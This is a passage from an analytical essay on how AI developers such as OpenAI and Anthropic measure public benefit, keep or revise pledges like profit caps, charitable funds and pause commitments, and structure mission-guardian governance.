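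One remedy is to define the goal more closely. Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, urged OpenAI to spell out in its public charter what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone. A company could go further and fix indicators in advance, along with the level that would count as failure. Some are easy to imagine:

| Kind of benefit | Possible indicator | What the indicator would miss |
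|---|---|---|
| Useful products | Time saved in a trial with a comparison group | Losses to people outside the trial |
| Avoiding harm | Serious incidents per million users; safety tests run as announced | A catastrophe that has not happened yet |
| Fair distribution | Share of the gains that reaches the poorer half of the world | Gains that have no price |
| Giving | Money paid out compared with money pledged | Whether the grants did any good |

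A company can meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, Anthropic could stop blocking legitimate researchers by switching off its safeguards, but this would also give criminals access. It would therefore need to report both how many researchers it wrongly blocks and how many attackers it fails to stop.

Outsiders could also set the standard or check the results. B Lab, a nonprofit in Philadelphia, certifies companies on their social and environmental practices, and some public benefit corporations seek its approval. Such a standard would reveal little about whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Companies can also decline to be assessed. The trustees who comment on Anthropic's report have the advantage of no financial stake, but they elect most of the board whose work they assess.

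With these remedies, people could identify a company's specific failures, such as a missed payment or a safety test it never ran, but they would not know whether it had benefited humanity overall. The remedies work best for giving and for useful products, and worst for rare catastrophes, where a good record may only mean that nothing has gone wrong so far.

### Free access that wins customers

Anthropic gives charities discounts on Claude, and 25,000 of them use its nonprofit version, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits*. Most have fewer than ten staff. At one, Allies Against Slavery, the only person working on government affairs used Claude to analyse more than 750 state policies on human trafficking. A separate programme places fellows in nonprofits and gives at least 400 host organisations $10,000 each plus free Claude credits, Fortune (2026) reported.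 Critics see AI companies' donations as a bid for goodwill. Anthropic says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that its discounts have both public and for-profit value.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic gives a food bank credits with a list price of $5,000. Supplying them costs Anthropic $1,000 in computing, and it expects to earn $1,500 later when the food bank becomes a paying customer, for a net gain of $500. If the credits save the food bank $8,000 of staff time, the food bank benefits too, and Anthropic's profit does not reduce that benefit.

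The offer is useful, but a company that listed it as a $5,000 donation would be claiming credit for a sacrifice it never made. Even the $8,000 saving may overstate the benefit. If a rival's free model would have saved the food bank $7,000, Claude has added only $1,000, and the food bank could lose that too if it comes to depend on Claude and the price goes up.

### A product that gravely harms a few

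Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot and each gets $100 of value from it in a year, or $10 billion in all. The chatbot also encourages 100 vulnerable users to kill themselves. If an economist counts each death as a loss of $10 million, the harm is $1 billion and the product has a net benefit of $9 billion.

But that sum leaves out what the company could have done instead. If a $50 million safeguard would have prevented 80 of the deaths, the company let $800 million of harm happen to save $50 million. It has failed on avoiding harm even though the product does more good than damage, and reporting only the net benefit would hide that failure. The product should be compared with the safest version the company could reasonably have sold, rather than with having no chatbot at all.

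Some harm would remain even after every reasonable precaution. Patients who accept medicines with rare, deadly side effects are warned of the risk and hope to benefit. A lonely teenager may have had no such warning, and a bystander attacked by a criminal with a model's help never had a choice. California and 15 other states have opened a safety investigation into OpenAI, according to TRT Haber's *Biyolojik silahlardan şantaja*, a Turkish report on the risks in Anthropic's prospectus. Investigators can ask what precautions a company considered and rejected, which its own benefit report may leave out, though an investigation is not a finding of fault.

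### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's capped-profit company, created in 2019, was the most ambitious attempt so far to build fair distribution into a developer's finances. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower limits for later investors.

An investor who put in $1 billion could therefore receive up to $100 billion. If the investor's share of the profits reached $150 billion, the nonprofit would get the extra $50 billion. If it reached only $90 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing from the cap. The arrangement was meant for the case in which AGI made its owners richer than any company had ever made anyone, so it did little for the public if the company had ordinary or even very great success.

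OpenAI's profit cap was a contractual term, so it bound investors only as long as the parties kept it. According to The Fletcher School, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on condition that the money would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more traditional company without caps. Sam Altman argued in May 2025 that the cap had suited a world with one dominant AGI project but not a world with many. That is an odd reason to remove the cap, because it costs investors nothing if competition keeps profits below it. Investors' insistence on removing it suggests that they thought it might one day cost them a lot.

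The cap ended with the restructuring of 28 October 2025, when the Delaware Attorney General (2025) announced that she did not object. In its place the nonprofit received 26% of the new company's shares. A simplified case shows what it exchanged. Imagine that a single investor had put in $1 billion and would otherwise receive everything the company ever paid out:

| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with 26% of shares |
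|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | Nothing | $13 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

OpenAI had many investors with different caps, so its actual break-even point would be different, but the pattern is the same. The nonprofit is better off if OpenAI does moderately well and much worse off if it does extremely well, which is the outcome the cap was meant for. The deal also gave the nonprofit rights to more shares if their price rises more than tenfold, which would narrow the gap if OpenAI does extremely well.

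### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues proposed a different contract in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI developer would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits, measured against world economic output. Signing early is cheap because no company expects to earn so much, and the promise might win goodwill from staff and governments in the meantime.

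They sketched a sliding scale, like the brackets of an income tax. Assume that the world produces $120 trillion a year and that the company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of that, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above. A company with an annual profit of $3 trillion would then owe:

| Part of the profit | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
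| First $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $3 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |

The total is about $371 billion, or 12% of the company's profit.

Anthropic would owe nothing today. For the third quarter of 2026, thezvi cites an adjusted operating margin of 11% on revenue of $16.8 billion, which is about $7 billion a year in operating profit. The lowest threshold is about 16 times that. Yet Anthropic's owners already have shares worth more than $1 trillion, because buyers are paying now for profits they expect later. A clause that depends on profits would miss these gains, perhaps for decades if the company kept reinvesting what it earned.

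A signed clause would be binding if it named a recipient who could sue for the money. No leading developer is known to have signed one. The closest existing arrangement is Anthropic's new fund, which depends on the company's value rather than its profits.

### What OpenAI has pledged

At the end of 2025 the OpenAI Foundation held shares worth about $140.2 billion and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, roughly 25 cents for every $1,000 it held.

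In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and for protection against the dangers of AI, without saying when it would spend the money. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) describes a second pledge, made in March 2026, of at least $1 billion within a year for causes including life sciences, jobs and community programmes. By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*, a Chinese news report. It therefore appears to be keeping its one-year pledge.

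The law restricts what this money is spent on more than when it is spent. Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit's directors owe duties to its mission and to the public it serves, and must ensure it carries out its charitable purpose. They cannot pay the money to investors as a dividend. But the $25 billion is only an announcement, and the board could take 50 years to spend it without breaking its word. Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure* reported that Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that will serve the company's interests. The Foundation's wealth does give it a reason to want OpenAI's share price to rise, even when caution would lower it.

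### What Anthropic and its founders have pledged

In October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. At the closing price on the first day of trading, that 5% was worth between $65 billion and $90 billion, depending on which shares one counts. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline.

Anthropic has not disclosed the baseline or how it will calculate the steps, as Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* pointed out. The method greatly affects how large the fund could become. If the company grows to ten times its baseline value and each step requires a 50% rise from the step before, it passes five steps and the fund could reach 15% of the shares. If each step is instead half of the original baseline, the same growth passes 18 steps and the fund could reach 41%. In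 either case, the board could decline to add anything.

The first 5% also still needed shareholders' approval after the IPO, though the founders' majority could probably pass an ordinary vote alone. Anthropic will own the fund outright, and the fund will be a limited liability company rather than a charity. Anthropic says this will let it choose between different forms of giving, including direct payments to groups of people, and has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political donations. But this structure also keeps the shares under the company's control until the fund sells them or gives them away, and other shareholders lose nothing until then. Elon Musk, a competitor, recommended giving the shares directly to the public.

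Dario Amodei has cited the fund as an example of Anthropic's willingness to bear costs, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that it is a substantial example. It will be one if the money is paid out.

The seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Together they own about 10% of the company, so the pledge covers about 8% of it, worth more than $100 billion on the first day of trading. The pledge, the fund and a scheme that matches employees' donations bring the total for public purposes to roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. Subtracting the founders' 8% and the fund's 5% leaves about 7% for employees' gifts and the matching scheme. Employees who pledge shares to charity also receive special votes in the company, as thezvi explains, so some of them gain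 influence as well as giving up money.

| Pledge | What is binding |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake | The Foundation must use it for its charitable mission, at no fixed pace |
| Foundation's $25 billion | Nothing beyond that duty; no deadline |
| Foundation's $1 billion by March 2027 | A public promise, but the grants it has paid are final |
| First 5% for Anthropic's fund | Depended on shareholders' approval as of October 2026; Anthropic controls the fund |
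| Later 2% steps | Nothing; the board decides each time |
| Founders' 80% | A personal promise, unless a founder has signed the shares away |

Even if both companies pay everything they have promised, the money may not be distributed fairly. A person who loses a job to AI has no claim on either fund. The donors will decide who gets the money, and they could spend all of it on medical research without replacing anyone's lost wages. OpenAI's advisory board urged it to consult communities about how AI affects them as it plans its grants. Anthropic has not yet said who will qualify for its fund.

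## Mission commitments and whether they are kept

A mission commitment is a public promise about purpose or conduct that could require an organisation to give up profit. Some are pledges of money, but AI companies have also promised to halt work, share research and help a rival, and keeping such a promise could cost more than any donation.

A company that abandons a mission commitment has gone back on its word, but usually nobody can take it to court, whereas a contract gives a named party the right to sue. Slogans and forecasts are weaker. A slogan such as "AI for everyone" is too vague to require anything, and a forecast only describes what a company expects. When OpenAI applied for charitable status in 2016, it wrote that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment", as TRT World reported. It now sells commercial products on a huge scale, but a plan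 can change without anyone breaking their word. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told the outlet that OpenAI only had to report the change on its tax returns, which it did.

### Four tests of a promise

How far a stranger can rely on such a promise depends on four things:

1. Is it specific about what triggers it and what the company must then do?
2. Can outsiders see a breach?
3. What does a breach cost the company?
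4. Who can change the text?

Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 50% on a named weapons test until an outside auditor approves its safeguards, and to pay a named charity $1 billion if it breaks that promise. The promise is specific, the auditor would notice a breach, and a breach would be expensive. But the promise offers no protection if the chief executive can delete it the night before a release. A promise that fails all four tests can still be sincere, though only people who know the managers well could tell.

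### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did, because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

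Few companies in any industry have promised to help a competitor win, as OpenAI did. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites this promise, together with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure that aligned the company's incentives with a good outcome.

The clause has a probability and a time limit, so it is more specific than most mission statements. But the Charter leaves OpenAI to estimate the rival's chance of success and decide whether its values are good enough. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees, has a fair claim to be safety-conscious. But OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not ahead, or that its values were wrong, and no outsider could prove otherwise. OpenAI has not stepped aside for any rival, and nobody can show that the clause required it to.

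The Charter sets no penalty for a breach and no procedure for changing the text. Euronews (2026) reported that in April 2026 OpenAI issued new principles that omitted the promise to step aside. Earlier that month, Sam Altman had written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the remedy is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. That is a reasonable argument against helping a single project finish first. But the Charter still contained the promise and was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had two statements of principle that were inconsistent on whether it would ever step aside.

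### The word "safely"

American charities describe their mission on a yearly tax return, which the Internal Revenue Service makes public. OpenAI changed its description six times in nine years (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). For 2022 and 2023, it wrote that it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On the return for 2024, which it filed in late 2025, the mission was only to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Willison (2026) compared the filings year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* and found that OpenAI had deleted almost all of the earlier text.

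A scholar of nonprofit governance, writing in The Conversation, took the new wording as an explicit sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety, but the evidence is weaker than that. The wording closely follows the mission sentence in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which also lacked the word "safely", although the Charter went on to promise safe AGI. OpenAI may just have copied a sentence it had used for years. It had also been taking investors' money since 2019, so the words about financial return were out of date long before it removed them.

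The wording does have one practical consequence. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California, the directors of its for-profit company must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions. The scholar argues that it will be hard to hold them to safety if the mission does not mention it. A director could answer that an AGI that kills people does not benefit all of humanity. But that answer is weaker when a smaller danger comes with large benefits, and there critics could have cited the word "safely" if the mission included it.

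### Promises to pause

The companies' most demanding commitments are in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy's "if-then" rules, if a model could do something dangerous, such as help a person with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic needed certain safeguards before going further. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

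Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model needed safeguards that were not ready. It would first try temporary measures, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If those were not enough, it would withdraw the model from customers or delete its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

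A footnote weakened these commitments. If a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, as long as it admitted the overall risk and pressed the American government to act. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, traces the history of this exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic widened it in the second version.

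Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026).

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main promise | Not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | To keep existing protections, publish safety goals and report on risk; stronger measures are recommendations for the whole industry |
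| Safeguards not ready | Temporary measures, then withdrawal; no training of comparable models until security is adequate | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors; otherwise Anthropic may pause if it chooses |
| AI that dramatically speeds up AI research | Security against theft by states, at minimum | Similar security is a recommendation; Anthropic promises research towards it |
| Reporting | Summaries of safety assessments with each release | A risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
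| Who can change the text | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same |

Anthropic must delay a very capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it can stop delaying once it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must also delay until it has matched them. But it has no duty to delay if rivals are close behind and less careful, which is the situation Anthropic says it fears. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start with strong requirements that it could lower if rivals were lax, and now starts with weaker ones that it will raise if rivals are strict or far behind.

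The difference between the 2025 and 2026 texts began to matter in practice in November 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had examined Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported that Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, wrote that Anthropic seemed already to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The 2025 text would have required security against state-backed thieves before Anthropic trained or released a model at the comparable level, unless the company used the footnote, whereas crossing the threshold in the 2026 text mainly brought duties to monitor,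 research and report.

METR's part in this is encouraging for the second test, since an outside group with enough access recognised the event before the company announced it. But Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, and said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

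The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached danger thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute's reviewers include prominent critics of the industry. That is a reason to treat its grades with caution, but anyone can check the finding on Anthropic by reading the two texts.

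The institute also recorded that Anthropic kept a promise and lost a Pentagon contract as a result. The company had refused to allow unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Yet by the institute's account, Anthropic is also one of four companies that once banned military uses and gradually dropped the ban.

### How many commitments companies keep

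A few famous promises may not be representative, so it helps to look at whole sets of them. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release and protecting their weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. On the security of model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

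These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but keeps quiet about it, perhaps for decent security reasons, would still get zero. The study therefore shows that for about half of what companies promised, the public cannot tell whether they did it. It does not show that they broke those promises. Most of the commitments also required little extra work, since a company that sells AI to businesses would test its models and hire security staff anyway. The White House Accord of September 2026 is another set of voluntary commitments.

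At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and four more joined later. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Williams and Freund counted 12 companies with frameworks by early 2026, including Anthropic, so at most 60% of the 20 signatories had one a year after the deadline. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging two signatories, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai, to publish full frameworks.

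That count covers documents, not their contents. A company that has published a framework but no longer promises to stop at its own thresholds has kept only the easier part of the Seoul commitment.

### Why companies say they changed course

Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for its revision, in a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The full argument is that if one developer stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models.

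Whether that is right depends on the numbers. Suppose each of three developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, for a total of about 3%. If one of them pauses, the total falls to 2%. Carrying on is safer only if that developer's safety research, shared with the other two, cuts the risk from each of the three by more than a third. This also assumes it could not do the research while paused. A company might have that much influence on its rivals, but the influence is hard to measure, and the company has a strong commercial reason to overestimate it.

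Anthropic (2026), announcing the new version, also argued that policies should follow evidence. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic found that some of the safeguards it had imagined for later models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

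Williams and Freund add that a pause pledge can make a company less honest. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would stop the business, managers have a reason to conclude that it hasn't. Williams and Freund had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. But they also worried that the company was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that others would drop their pledges without publishing similar reports.

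### A justified revision or a broken promise

Companies should sometimes change their safety policies. In the first year under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) finished one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six because the shorter interval led to rushed work. Few people would call that a betrayal. Whether a larger change is justified depends mostly on whether the company learned something it could not have known when it made the promise, and on whether the new policy still protects the people the old one was meant to protect.

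Anthropic's revision partly meets the first standard. Anthropic did discover that the tests were weak, but competition was not a new problem. The 2023 policy already had an exception for reckless rivals, and a promise to pause is only useful when others are racing ahead. Anthropic writes in the new policy that a world in which one developer pauses while others press on "has not yet arisen", though it thinks this is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore gave up the pledge because of a prediction. But it did so openly and before the pledge required it to pause, which is better than waiting until then.

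An earlier change was less open. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released a model under the third level without having fully defined the fourth. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The promise's removal appeared in a marked-up copy of the policy but not in the company's main summary of changes.

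People had also relied on the pause pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the revision broke promises on which many people had based important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, gives the fairest defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. But he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself to keep them. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic failed to correct this impression. A company that benefits when people overestimate its promise bears some of the blame when they feel deceived, even if a footnote technically allowed the change.

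The company does worse by the second standard. The new risk reports give the public more information than the old policy did, but they protect people only if somebody acts on them. Mowshowitz, in his second post on the new policy, calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. Anthropic could change the old policy just as freely, which is the strongest reason not to have relied on it. The people a pause would protect had no vote on either version. So by revising the policy, Anthropic broke the promise it had let people believe it was making, though not quite the one it had written down.

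### Promises to slow down together

A company can promise to slow down if its rivals do, since they may not follow a unilateral pause. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute examined the conditions, which would require well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

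A conditional promise can have value, since arms-control treaties are conditional too, but a treaty names its parties, its limits and usually its inspectors. Without these, five companies can each promise to stop if the other four do, and if one refuses, the other four can continue without breaking their promises. The blog Tech Trenches called Anthropic's version a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of the rivals will never stop.

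On 12 September Dario Amodei went further, proposing three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would first give outside evaluators access like an employee's and let them report on whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits to the speed of progress, which would need government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Backing the general direction doesn't commit a company to anything, but the promise to admit evaluators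 is specific, and outsiders can check whether it is kept.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It would begin training its next model in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

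Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The article accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal trouble. It is also uncertain how much the delay cost Anthropic. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day regardless of the news. The company had released its newest models three weeks earlier, so the delay did not hold back what it was already selling.

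The delay is still better evidence of restraint than any of the conditional statements, because Anthropic acted without a guarantee that others would follow. It also came after the company had dropped its pledge to pause, which suggests that managers' current wishes can matter more than their earlier written commitments. The delay therefore offers little assurance about how future managers will act. The promised evaluators could make the next delay easier to check. If they could publish the planned and actual start dates of large training runs at both Anthropic and OpenAI, each company would know whether the other had slowed down and would have one less excuse for not doing the same.

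## Who controls the company, and can anyone overrule profit?

Anthropic's managers delayed their next training run in November 2026, but other managers could have decided differently. Founders set up a mission guardian, which can put the mission above investors' returns, so that such decisions depend less on who is in charge.

According to Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, founders who give guardians power over a company must believe that the company should serve society, that directors chosen by investors will not reliably make it do so, and that somebody else can act on society's behalf. Fried and Reiter call these guardians "agents without principals", and it is hard to be confident that they will represent society well. Humanity cannot vote out a guardian who misjudges its interests, the way investors can vote out a director who loses their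 money. A company also can't pay guardians by results, since nobody can measure the benefit to humanity precisely enough to put it in a contract.

A guardian may be able to make certain decisions itself, or only to choose the people who make them. The OpenAI Foundation can do some of both, while Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust mainly chooses the decision-makers.

### OpenAI's Foundation

The Foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of stock, Class N, which is separate from its 26% stake in the company. (Anthropic's Class N is unrelated and carries no general vote.) According to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), OpenAI's Class N stock gives the Foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over "safety and security decisions". The Foundation could sell its whole stake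 and keep both powers. Bracy, who wrote the article with Orson Aguilar, belongs to a coalition of more than 50 organisations that wants regulators to examine OpenAI more closely.

Bracy points out that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define "safety and security decisions". Withholding a model that could help someone build a weapon is clearly such a decision, but doubling the computing budget to get a much more capable model a year earlier may not be, even though it could affect safety more. In a serious dispute, the Foundation and the company might first have to argue about whose decision it was.

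The Foundation uses its authority through a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand safeguards and halt a release. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, every other director of the Foundation, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, which Kolter attended only as an observer.

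This overlap lets the guardians know what the company is doing, because they attend its board meetings. But directors who have approved a product for the company are unlikely to object to it when they meet as the charity's board. Altman also belonged to the body that was supposed to supervise him. The directors' legal duty does change between the two meetings, and under OpenAI's agreement with California they must consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, even as directors of the company. Still, the agreement relies on them to ignore the company's revenue.

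The Foundation's directors choose their own successors. This protects them from investors, but a board that grew too close to management could keep appointing people who were equally close.

### Anthropic's seven seats

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes directors through its single Class T share. Under the original design, it would choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). The board now has seven seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists who held them in early October, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) describes the new rules in the final prospectus.

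| Seats | Who filled them before the listing | Who fills them now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Common shareholders, who chose Dario and Daniela Amodei | The general shareholder vote, of which the founders' special share has 50.1% |
| 1 | Preferred shareholders, who chose Yasmin Razavi | The same general vote |
| 4 | The Trust, which had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan and left one seat empty | The Trust, though one of the four seats needs a further approval |

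The change left investors with less power. Holders of preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, used to have their own director, but the founders can now fill that seat too.

The Trust's majority depends on one seat. While its fourth seat was empty in October, the board had three directors from the Trust and three from shareholders, and Anthropic's certificate of incorporation at the time let the chief executive break ties, as loops noted. If the founders can withhold the further approval, they can reject every candidate for that seat and hold the Trust to three of six directors. If the old rule on ties also survived the listing, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would then break any tie.

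There are five trustee positions, one of which was empty when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and appoint new trustees by majority vote. Zinner reported that they must give advance notice of an appointment to the board committee on which Daniela Amodei sits. This gives management a chance to object before the trustees commit themselves, but not a veto.

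The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can have one, so the directors are not necessarily as independent as the trustees. A charitable fund that Hastings set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the IPO, and Liddell proposed to buy about $3 million, according to Financial Express. Hastings would not profit personally from the fund, which must give its money to charity.

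### The founders' special share

The seven founders hold the Class F share through their own company, and each has one vote on how to use it. Any four can therefore direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. Dario Amodei cannot direct it alone, so power is less concentrated than at SpaceX, where Elon Musk has most of the votes. If the seven cannot form a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*.

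The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the total vote, according to Financial Express's figures. If all seven agree, they control roughly 61% of the vote (50.1% plus about 11%), and all other shareholders together have about 39%.

The founders are mission guardians too, because investors did not choose them and cannot remove them from the company that holds the share. Protos quotes Anthropic's claim that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Unlike the trustees, each founder owns about 238 million shares, worth some $23 billion at the closing price on the first day of trading. A safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost each founder $2.3 billion on paper and cost the trustees nothing. About $460 million of each founder's loss would come from the fifth of their wealth that they have not promised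 to give away.

The founders' control can end. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, Libnanews reported. Class A shareholders would then fill the three general seats, and the Trust would keep its four. Directors would also begin serving staggered three-year terms, with about a third of the board up for election each year, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. A hostile investor who bought most of the public shares would need years to replace even the directors that shareholders elect.

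### Who can remove the Trust

Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that, as they understood it, a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders could dismiss its guardians. They called this power a "kill switch". Anthropic, which calls it a failsafe, had not published the full details. In October, loops searched the certificate of incorporation and found no way for shareholders to override the Trust. The certificate did allow the Class T share to become an ordinary share, but only if the Trust and supermajorities of several classes of stock agreed. loops concluded that the kill switch must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

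Three weeks later, the prospectus revealed that the founders and employees can also overrule the Trust by acting together, as thezvi reported. Employees would use Class E shares, which Anthropic distributes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These shares expire when the founders' share does.

Outside investors are in a weaker position than before, and the Trust's most important critics are now inside the company. Outside investors hold only about 39% of the general vote, so they could not form a supermajority if the founders opposed it. They could remove the Trust by themselves only if the rules excluded the founders' special share from the count.

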